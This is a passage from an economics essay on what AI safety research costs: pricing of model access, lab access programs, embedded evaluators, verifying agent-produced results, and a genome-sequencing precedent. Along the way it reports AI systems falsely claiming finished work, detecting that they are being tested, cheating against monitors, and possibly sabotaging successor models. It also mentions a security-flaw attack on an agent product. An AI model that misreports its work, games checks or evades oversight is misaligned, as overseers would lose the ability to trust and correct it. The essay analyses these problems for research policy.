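If the owner sells at cost, the funder gets the whole saving of 79. If the owner is the only seller and knows the funder's valuation, it raises its price from 20 to 99 and takes the whole saving. An open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, limits what the owner can charge. If the job costs 60 in total with such a model, the funder will pay the owner at most 59.

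Charging 99 moves money from the funder to the owner, but the research still happens. Research can be lost if the owner must charge everyone the same price. Suppose a second funder values a different result at 40. At a price of 99 the owner sells only to the first funder and gains 84, while at 39 it sells to both and gains 48. It therefore charges 99, and nobody does the second project, although it would cost only 16. If that result is worth 400 to society as a whole, the loss is 384.

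When funders buy research in small units, the outcome depends on η, the number that sets how quickly additional research loses value. Let w be the labor cost of a unit and k the owner's cost of supplying access. If η is below 1, a sole seller with one price for everyone earns most when the funders' unit cost is

c = (w + k) / (1 − η)

At η = 1/2, funders pay twice the real cost and buy a quarter as much research as they would if the owner sold at cost. Cheaper labor still helps them, because their unit cost falls in proportion to the real cost, from 190 to 32 as w falls from 80 to 1. If η is 1 or more, funders cut their purchases so little that the owner gains from every price increase. Only the alternative then limits the price, so funders in the example would pay 60 per result even if labor were free.

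In 1986 the economist David Teece explained why inventors often lose the profits from their inventions. The British company EMI developed the CT scanner, but competitors with better sales, training and service networks took the market. Teece called assets like these complementary, and argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets it needs. Published safety methods are easy to copy, and a frontier model can be the complementary asset they need.

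American courts have occasionally made the owners of an essential input share it. In 1912 the Supreme Court ordered a group of railroads that controlled the rail crossings at St. Louis to admit competitors on reasonable terms. A similar rule for models could hold the price of access near 15 in the example, but it would also reduce the reward for building the next model.

### What owners charge

Developers don't appear to charge safety researchers anything close to what the results are worth. On the earlier figures, a human researcher costs $150 an hour and an agent costs about $4, including about 58 cents that Anthropic spends to serve the model. If one agent-hour replaced one researcher-hour, the switch would save about $149. The funder would get $146 of that and Anthropic would get $3.42, or about 2 percent. If it took ten agent-hours to replace one researcher-hour, Anthropic's share would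 be about 24 percent. These shares don't subtract the cost of training the model, so they aren't pure rent.

Model owners post prices for all their customers and cannot see how much a safety result is worth to a particular funder. They also compete with one another. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI charges $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, the same as for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI says that another model, Terra, performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price.

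Open-weight models limit prices further. If they trail the best closed models by about four months, a funder that needs good agents can use slightly weaker open ones or wait a few months for them to match today's closed models. Researchers can also study an open-weight model more closely than a closed one, because they can read its internal states and retrain it. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for such work. One suggested project is to develop safeguards that still work after someone retrains a model to remove them. But a team studying a failure seen only in the newest closed model cannot use an open one instead.

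Some owners charge safety researchers nothing. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes free credits for work on alignment and safety. OpenAI offers outside researchers a five-month fellowship with a stipend, compute support and credits, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. In a separate program for scientists, Anthropic gives free credits and in return requires recipients to take part in surveys and interviews, which it may analyze for its own research.

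Model owners have a private reason to give outsiders generous access, since they benefit from what outsiders find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The center found two new security flaws and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI would have suffered serious harm if criminals had found the flaws first.

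### What money does not buy

These programs mostly give researchers free use of products that are already on sale. OpenAI's fellows have no access to its internal systems, and Anthropic said in 2025 that its program did not cover nonpublic or experimental models, which have no posted price.

Access to unreleased models matters because some of the danger comes before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Companies also use their models internally, often long before selling them, and a misaligned model could try to corrupt its successor during that time. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, now works as an outside evaluator inside OpenAI, so it has a stake in this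 argument.

Staged release keeps many researchers out for longer. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos to selected organizations before the public. The public version may also have more safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards on a commercial product can hide a model's capabilities, and that rate limits may leave evaluators with too little data.

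Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only what the model writes. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator read all of the model's internal states and retrain it. Companies have usually given evaluators black-box access and little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

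AI companies have legitimate security reasons to limit access to their models. Evaluators with deep access can learn how to get past safeguards, and the word probabilities a model outputs can reveal its size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and secure rooms for reading documents. But someone at the company has to set up these measures, and the people who know how may be busy.

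An owner may also refuse access to avoid bad news. Suppose it expects a study to reveal a flaw that would cost it 500 in lost sales and delayed releases. Letting the team in now costs the owner 515 instead of 15, which is more than a funder that values the result at 100 would pay. If the public would gain 2,000 from learning about the flaw, refusing access causes a large loss to society. Owners have more reason to refuse when the flaw is more serious.

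Refusing access for security reasons can benefit everyone, because a leaked way around a model's safeguards also harms people outside the company. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer refused access for security or commercial reasons. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the information developers regard as trade secrets can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risks.

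### When data or compute can replace access

The owner of a model has less power over a researcher who can reach the same conclusion another way. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured when this is possible. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied each probe's size, the number of queries it could use, and how much of the audited model it could see. At the lowest level of access, a probe saw only the model's answers. Higher levels added the model's scores for those answers, then the internal states its hidden layers compute between question and answer.

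When the probes were used to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, extra data and compute helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access was decisive. In the third audit, which used probes to detect lies by four open-weight language models, access to one hidden layer was crucial, while extra data and compute helped modestly.

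In the earlier example, the open-weight model limited the owner's price to 59. The extra data and compute that an auditor could use instead also limit the price, so owners have little pricing power in fairness audits and a great deal in tests for manipulated answers. But the models in the first two audits were tiny, with five inputs in the fairness audit. Goyal and colleagues also note that better auditing methods might need fewer resources than theirs.

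The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a similar test of cheap labor. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions and could not query the main model involved in the attack. They relied heavily on AI agents to get through the records, but according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Cheap labor let the team cover more material in six days, but they still could not answer questions that required access to the model.

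### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

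AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and other experts signed within a week, calls for evaluators to control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and have the same access as a highly privileged employee. It also calls for protecting evaluators from lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering report.

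In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to get employee-like access. OpenAI's program, presented in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of its terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes others.

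| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with access to versions of the model and monitoring records | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI decides which staff they may talk to |
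| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessments are pilots, so the terms may improve, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a second one in early 2027 with broader access.

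Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its compute. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, while non-profits in discussions about pilots would use their own funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, which conflicts with the Forum's condition on other business.

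Owners want control over information in return for access. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version of the model and its unedited reasoning. In exchange, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report. Under the November terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research may publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the evaluators can say so.

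The right to describe these limits helps readers judge a report, but the evaluator still depends on the owner. METR and Redwood Research stood by their Hugging Face findings and said that editing had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond OpenAI's redactions. But they also told Reuters that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and edited the report. Suppose an evaluator gains 10 from publishing a harsh passage, values future access at 100, and thinks the passage would lower its chance of being invited back by 15 percentage points. Its expected loss of 15 exceeds its gain of 10, so it has reason to soften the passage.

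According to Reuters, developers have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time. This would reduce the risk of leaks but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company. Anthropic says that the evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, although it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

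### What the law could change

There is little evidence that researchers need a legal cap on the price of access. They can already buy access to released models at posted prices or get them free. Access to unreleased models is a harder problem, and a law would help only if it required owners to let qualified researchers use them.

Existing rules do little of this. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code allows three standards (best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes) but does not specify the access each requires. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching these standards to their own three levels of access, so that best practice would mean black-box access and the most demanding standard would mean white-box access.

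California's law SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, defined narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation and did not trigger this duty. A broader duty would still not give researchers a model to study. The White House accord commits companies to outside audits but does not specify how the audits should work.

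Legal protection for good-faith research would be easier to introduce. Testing a model's safeguards means trying to make it do things its owner forbids, which may break the terms of use. A law could stop the owner from suing researchers or closing their accounts, as long as they reported flaws responsibly. The owner would not have to reveal any secrets, but the law would help only with models that people can already use.

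For unreleased models, a regulator could choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers, and settle disputes about redactions. The evaluator in the example could then publish the harsh passage without risking a future invitation from the developer. Companies could still argue that a disclosure would endanger security, but the regulator would decide whether that was true.

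## The cost of verifying results

A team with chips and permission to study a frontier model still has to verify its results. It has to check incorrect candidates as well as correct ones, so the cost of verification depends on how many incorrect candidates the agents produce.

### What one sound result costs

Let c be the cost of producing one candidate result (production only, not the full unit cost that c stood for earlier), v the cost of verifying it, and π the share of candidates that hold up. A team needs 1/π candidates on average to get one sound result, so

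cost of one sound result = (c + v) / π

Suppose that verifying a candidate (v) costs $1,500, or ten hours of expert time at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, and that one candidate in five is sound. If producing a candidate (c) costs $4,000, each sound result costs $27,500. If agents cut c to $40, each sound result costs $7,700. The cost of production falls by a factor of 100, but the cost of a sound result falls by a factor of only 3.6. Verification rises from 27 percent of the total cost to 97 percent, and even if production were free, each sound result would still cost $7,500.

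However, π may fall too. A researcher who spends days on each idea drops many weak ones early, while agents can submit everything they try. If only one candidate in 20 holds up, a sound result costs $30,800, more than it did before agents were used. With these numbers, agents raise the cost of a sound result once π drops below about 5.6 percent. The amount of verification needed per sound result grows with the number of failures, whereas in the earlier example with fixed proportions it stayed the same however cheap labor became.

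An expert can reject an obviously broken experiment in minutes, so many of these would lower the average v along with π. Candidates that look sound until someone examines them closely take longer to reject.

### Why cheap production makes checking harder

Money may not buy more checking if the number of experts is fixed. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) describes a "verification multiplier": if researchers produce k times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewers have no more time, each manuscript gets about 1/k as much attention. With 1,000 hours of review, for example, going from 100 papers to 1,000 cuts the time for each from ten hours to one. Contest organizers face the same problem when entries become easy to produce.

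Reviewers also lose some of the signals that used to save them time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process behind it. A polished paper used to be some evidence that its author had worked carefully, but that evidence is weaker now that AI agents can easily produce polished papers without careful work.

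*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) includes this effect in an economic model of peer review, in which an editor decides which papers get a reviewer's time. In the model, better technology for producing research stops raising the amount of verified knowledge beyond a certain point and can lower it, even when the editor makes the best possible decisions. Actual peer review also shows signs of strain. A study in *Nature* reported that AI had generated 21 percent of the reviews for a major AI conference, according to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026).

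The volume could be far greater inside AI companies. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand researchers reading 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly a ten-thousandth of that.

The comparison exaggerates the problem, since nobody needs to read every intermediate step to judge a result, just as a laboratory director doesn't follow every thought of the staff. But people would have to rely on summaries written by other AI systems, and someone would have to check those summaries. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used agents in this way and found that the agents' reports often contained mistakes.

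### Why safety results may cost more to verify

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, a clear metric improves or it doesn't. Much capability research is of this kind, and so is safety work that reduces a measured rate of jailbreaks.
- In normal science, researchers have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments or check the mathematics. One safety example is the finding that training a model to write insecure code also made it misbehave in unrelated ways.
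- In conceptual research, people can only think and argue about the answer. Examples include judging whether a plan for controlling superhuman systems would work, and identifying threats that no current model poses.

People have a good record of settling questions in normal science but a much weaker one in conceptual fields such as philosophy. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating experimental safety research. Researchers can inspect and alter a model in ways that neuroscientists cannot with a brain, and they can run experiments at computer speed. He worries most about conceptual work, which he assumes will be necessary at some point on the way to safe superhuman AI.

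Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. They point out that safety researchers cannot measure whether a powerful model would cause serious harm if deployed, which is what they most want to know. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge what the results imply. In most sciences, later experiments expose errors of judgment, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

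Rare failures take many tests to rule out, even when researchers know exactly what to look for. If a model fails in one conversation in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 test conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. Testing the current model can't reveal a failure that will appear only in a more capable successor.

Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being tested in about 1 percent of transcripts, while probes of its internal states found signs of test awareness in 29 percent.

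Errors in agents' work may also be harder to notice than errors in human work. Developers train models partly on human approval, so Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be the ones people tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a reviewer would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29 percent of samples. People can catch such a claim by running the code, but they can't catch a flawed argument about a future model's motives that way. In the August experiment, the monitors flagged only 2.4 percent of the agents' methods as cheating. Anthropic gives no rate for the April experiment. Neither study shows how often agents would mislead reviewers on questions without a score.

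Verifying each paper separately may not be enough. Suppose ten papers each offer evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. If they all rely on the same assumption, with a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 10 percent. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share assumptions, so someone has to examine how the papers depend on one another, which adds to v.

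Carlsmith points out that capability researchers face some of the same difficulties. An agent that cheats on a coding task wastes a developer's money, so companies have a strong commercial reason to improve their checking. Some of the improvements will help safety research. But a company can repeat a failed training run, whereas it may not be able to undo deploying a dangerous model. It can therefore accept a cheaper check on a capability result than society should want on a safety result.

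### Is human judgment the lasting limit?

David Africa, who helped grade the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues, had argued four months earlier that execution was no longer the main constraint on alignment research. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), he expected agents to take over nearly all well-specified work, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model, within 6 to 12 months. He expected open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test for a known problem, to follow more slowly.

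He thought the lasting limits were formalizing questions and choosing directions. Formalizing means turning a vague worry into a question that research can answer. For example, someone has to define "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to write a test for it and trust that the test measures the right thing. Agents can suggest 20 definitions, but a person has to recognize which one captures the worry. Africa expected AI to make this work perhaps twice as productive, with no larger change within 18 months (by September 2027). In the formula, a correct answer to the wrong question doesn't count toward π.

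If he is right, cheap agents make people with good judgment more valuable. He recommends that funders pay for these people rather than for people who run experiments. His evidence is mostly informal. Three of the five research agendas he considered had not yet found precise questions to work on, and he calls the quantitative evidence "thin". The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed good engineering and poor judgment, as he would have predicted, but he graded one of their two papers himself.

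Anthropic's April experiment gives a reason to doubt that judgment will remain the limit. It suggested that agents could make up for weak judgment by trying a very large number of ideas, though this works only where there is a reliable score. Africa himself says the situation could change quickly if researchers found new ways to check claims about alignment, such as tools that turn a definition into testable predictions.

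Carlsmith describes how automated research might help produce such methods. Agents could run many experiments on ways to help people judge work beyond their expertise. For example, researchers could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reach them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether people find more of them with AI help. He admits such tests are harder to design for conceptual questions, where people often disagree about the right answer.

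The supply of human judges may also shrink. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer people able to verify results later. They also expect experts to record their judgments as training data for the systems that will replace them. These records would make AI systems better at checking, which could lower v even as the number of experts falls. Their conclusion that verification will hold back the economy depends on the cost of verification staying tied to human time while the cost of automation keeps falling.

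### When machines can do the checking

Some results already take very little work to verify. If an agent writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a computer program can check every step, although a person still has to confirm that the theorem matches the intended claim. AI systems can also find errors in less formal work. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes models that found subtle flaws in an advanced cryptography proof while following a procedure that made them criticize and correct their own reasoning.

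Agents can also screen work before experts see it. Suppose again that a candidate costs $40, an expert check costs $1,500, and one candidate in 20 is sound. An agent reviews each candidate for $10, and the expert checks only those that pass.

| What the agent reviewer rejects | Share of candidates the expert checks | Cost of one sound result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no agent review) | 100% | $30,800 |
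| 90% of flawed work, no sound work | 14.5% | $5,350 |
| 90% of flawed work, half of sound work | 12% | $9,200 |
| 30% of flawed work, no sound work | 71.5% | $22,450 |

Even a screen that rejects half of the good work cuts the cost by 70 percent. But if a team dropped the expert and accepted every candidate that passed the reviewer in the second row, each would cost about $345 and only 34 percent would be sound. Adding a second agent reviewer that makes different mistakes would raise the share to 84 percent. The share would stay at 34 percent if the second reviewer missed exactly the same flaws. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) warns of this case, since repeated agreement between models is not independent evidence.

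Automated checking therefore lowers v without lowering π only under two conditions. The check must test the claim itself, as a proof checker does, or something that reliably correlates with it. The agents that produce the work must also not be able to tune it against the check, as they could in the April experiment. If agents learn what a reviewer misses, the share of flawed work it rejects may fall, for example, from 90 percent to 30 percent.

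The reviewers' mistakes also have to differ from the producers', which is hard to ensure when both run on the same model or learned from similar data. Finally, people have to measure how much flawed work gets through, for example by planting known errors, and repeat the measurement whenever the models change. Failures of these conditions don't show up in the formula, because a team that stops detecting bad results will believe that π has risen.

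Chen and colleagues took some of these precautions. The agents had to write up each method before seeing its score, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit the result. They also never saw the final benchmark.

Bowkis and colleagues propose reducing how much people have to read by having agents periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. These studies would be scored on how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. Experts could then check the new studies closely. But if the original papers shared a false assumption, the new studies could preserve it.

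### Who can withhold verification

Ten hours that an expert spends checking one paper are not available for another, and the expert's time is excludable because an employer can decide which paper comes first. Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to check research on them work for developers. If competition between developers doubled the price of expert time, v would rise to $3,000, and the cost of the sound result would rise from $7,700 to $15,200.

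*The Benchmark Ceiling* uses data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who did AI training and evaluation work through one platform, micro1. They earned on average 15 to 25 percent more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. None of these fields is AI safety, and one platform may not represent the whole market, but the pattern suggests that people who can do hard checking already earn a scarcity rent.

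The result of a check becomes a public good once someone publishes it. Suppose ten developers would each gain $1,000 from knowing whether a safety method works, and finding out costs $1,500. The knowledge is worth $10,000 to them together, but none will pay for it alone. A developer may also prefer to skip the check if other people would bear most of the harm from a mistake. Catalini and colleagues call the hidden risks that build up this way a "Trojan Horse" externality and recommend that governments treat verification infrastructure as a public good.

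Published benchmarks are public goods too, and they spread the cost of verification over everyone who uses them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* models the shortfall with a number α, the share of a benchmark's social value that its producer captures. The producer invests until

α · (social value of one more unit of investment) = cost of that unit

The best investment for society is the amount a producer would choose if it captured all the value (α = 1). If each doubling of investment adds the same value and total cost is proportional to the square of investment, a producer that captures a tenth of the value invests 32 percent of the best amount for society.

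Unlike a proven theorem, a benchmark gets less useful as its questions become too easy for newer models. Publishing the questions makes the benchmark available to everyone but shortens its useful life, because the questions can end up in training data and developers can tune their models to them.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends keeping the current questions secret while publishing how the testers write them, who the testers are and how they check for leaks. The questions would be excludable, but the scores would remain a public good. Whoever holds the questions would have a lot of power, since a developer that held them could choose ones that favor its own models. The paper therefore calls for public funding and for institutions independent of the companies they test.

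Agents could make worn-out tests easier to replace. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that takes a few examples of a newly discovered failure and generates a realistic test for it, one that the model being tested would struggle to recognize as a test. If this worked, researchers could start scoring progress on some new failures soon after finding them. Experts would still have to verify that each test measures the intended failure, but only once per test instead of once per candidate.

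## A precedent: the fall in genome sequencing costs

The cost of genome sequencing has fallen much further than the cost of any safety research. Sequencing a genome means working out the order of the chemical units, called bases, in an organism's complete DNA. A human genome has about 3 billion bases. Published sequences are public goods, so markets should supply too few of them, and the history of sequencing helps show whether lower costs correct this.

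### From $95 million to $500

Since 2001, the US government's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs at the sequencing centers it funds. The table's figures for September 2001 and 2022 come from DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a copy of the NHGRI data series, and the rest come from the institute's own account.

| Date | Approximate cost | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
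| 1990 to 2003 | $500 million to $1 billion | The first human genome, including the maps it required |
| September 2001 | $95 million | One human-sized genome |
| 2003 | $50 million | A second genome of the same quality as the first, if anyone had made one |
| 2006 | $14 million | A high-quality draft |
| Mid-2015 | Just above $4,000 | A high-quality draft |
| Late 2015 | Below $1,500 | A high-quality draft |
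| 2022 | $500 | One human-sized genome |

The cost fell 190,000-fold between 2001 and 2022. If it had halved every two years, roughly the pace of improvement in computer chips, it would have fallen about 1,300-fold, to $73,000. The actual cost fell at close to that pace until January 2008, when the centers switched to machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once.

NHGRI's series includes the cost of labor, chemicals, machines and submitting data to a public database. It excludes quality control, the development of better methods, and any analysis after the first processing of the data, such as assembling the fragments, finding where a person's DNA differs from other people's, and working out what the differences mean.

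The meaning of "genome" also changed. Since 2008 the figures have assumed that researchers compare the fragments with an existing human genome, which is much easier than assembling them from nothing. The $500 genome therefore depends on that existing genome, a public good that cost at least $500 million to produce.

Part of the saving also came from skipping one of the most labor-intensive steps. For the first genome, specialists closed gaps and corrected errors, a process called finishing, which cost about $150 million on top of about $300 million for the draft. According to NHGRI, nearly all human genomes sequenced in 2015 were unfinished drafts. These were acceptable for most purposes because a finished genome already existed.

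### Daily release came before cheap sequencing

The first human genome came mainly from the Human Genome Project, which laboratories in six countries carried out between 1990 and 2003 with public and charitable money. A scientist quoted in UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* says biologists at the time usually kept their data to themselves for as long as they could. A laboratory that released data early risked letting a competitor publish the discoveries in it.

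In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed on the Bermuda Principles. *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence* (Guyer, 1998) records that laboratories were to release assembled stretches of 1,000 to 2,000 bases within 24 hours. The previous American rule had allowed six months. In 1998 scientists at a third meeting called for all publicly funded large-scale sequencing to follow the same standard, whatever the organism. They signed as individuals, and their statement did not bind any funding agency.

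The funders' power helps explain why the laboratories complied. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces daily sharing to biologists studying a small worm, who shared data to check one another's work and avoid duplication. Extending the practice to the human genome depended on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, which together paid for 90 percent of the sequencing. Germany, France and Japan had policies that conflicted with daily release and had to make exceptions to remain in the project. American laboratories that broke the rule could expect it to count against them in later grant applications.

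The participants also had their own reasons to share. Daily release helped them coordinate, and many feared that companies would patent genes and charge for their use. These benefits reduced the gap between private and social returns, but some leading scientists still worried about releasing poor data or losing the chance to publish first.

The rule came 12 years before the sudden fall in cost. Low cost therefore cannot explain why the first human genome became public.

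Funders later extended the principle. In 2003 a meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, that Wellcome organized called for other large projects that produce data for a whole field to release it early. In 2014 the NIH adopted a broader policy for the large-scale genomic research it funds. Open release became harder, however, once projects collected DNA from identifiable people, and Cook-Deegan et al. (2017) describe how daily, unrestricted release had to adapt. The 2014 policy therefore lets the NIH restrict some human data to researchers who apply for access.

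### What Celera's restrictions cost

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and his backers formed a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome within three years. The public project responded by moving its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promising an earlier draft. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued and by 2003 had covered every gene in Celera's draft.

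For up to two years, some genes were therefore available only from Celera. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, counted 1,682 of them, about 6 percent of known genes. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute it, and companies had to negotiate a license to sell products based on it. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access to the database, although they knew the same sequences would soon be free. Venter explained that his customers "didn't want to wait for it".

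The effect of access can be separated from the effect of cost in this episode because two groups of genes became known in the same year, with similar technology, but researchers could use one group freely and the other only on Celera's terms. By 2009 the freely available genes had an average of 2.1 scientific publications each, compared with 1.2 for Celera's. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 5.4 percent of the freely available genes and 3 percent of Celera's.

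These differences could exaggerate the effect, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, and Celera's genes may have been less interesting. Williams therefore adjusted for how much researchers had published about each gene before it was sequenced, and the estimated reduction in later research and products fell to between 20 and 30 percent.

Williams also tracked the same genes over time and found that publications increased when Celera's restrictions ended. A further test compared 1,047 Celera genes that the public project resequenced in 2002 with 635 that it resequenced in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene would fall into. The genes resequenced in 2003 eventually attracted as many new publications a year as the others, but less was known about their links to disease and other traits until at least 2008. The data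 fit a permanent loss of about a year of research.

Even when a license would have benefited both Celera and a company with a promising idea, the two may have failed to agree on one. Celera may not have known how much the company's product would cost to develop, and the company may have hesitated to reveal its idea before signing. Williams cites a finding that only 23 percent of licenses in chemicals and pharmaceuticals are signed before the licensee invests. A company that invests first has less bargaining power, so some companies may never start.

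Celera may still have helped research overall. Many observers credit the competition with speeding up the public project, though Williams does not estimate by how much. Williams calculates that Celera's genes would have had about 1,400 more publications by 2009 if researchers had studied them as much as other genes. That is about 2.5 percent of the gene publications the study counted over those nine years. If publications came at a steady rate, getting the whole genome three months earlier would have offset the loss. The 1,400 figure comes from the simple comparison, so the true loss was probably smaller.

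### Open archives and a nine-month head start

Cheaper sequencing let public funders study many more people. The 1000 Genomes Project, which ran from 2008 to 2015, sequenced 2,504 people from 26 populations and put the data online for anyone to use. The volunteers had agreed to open release, and the project collected no medical information about them. This made the data easy to share but less useful for finding the causes of disease.

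Public archives store much of the resulting data. Three databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, exchange new sequences every day, and journals generally require authors to deposit theirs. The American database, GenBank, has doubled in size roughly every 18 months since 1982. Storing data on this scale takes continuing public money. In 2011 the US National Center for Biotechnology Information announced that it would phase out its archive of raw sequencing data because of budget limits, and the archive survived only because the NIH continued to fund it.

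UK Biobank, a charity that has followed the health of half a million volunteers since the 2000s, used public and private money to sequence their genomes. According to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *World’s largest genetic project opens the door to new era for treatments*, laboratories sequenced 491,554 genomes between 2018 and early 2022. The government paid £30 million for the first 50,000. The other 450,000 or so cost £200 million, or about £440 each.

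Four drug companies (Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson) paid £25 million each toward the £200 million, and the government and Wellcome paid £50 million each. In return, the companies could use the data for nine months before other researchers. The deal copied an earlier one for the protein-coding parts of the participants' genomes. When the companies signed, BioPharma Dive reported that they would also get an exclusive period for the first batch of about 125,000 genomes.

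The head start raised the private return enough to bring in £100 million, and it probably did little harm to society. If it delayed every benefit of the data by nine months, then at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the delay would reduce the total value of those benefits by about 3.6 percent. Suppose that without the companies, public funders would have bought only half as many genomes, and that these would have been worth two-thirds as much as the full set. The delay would then be well worth accepting, because the companies' money would have added the other third of the value.

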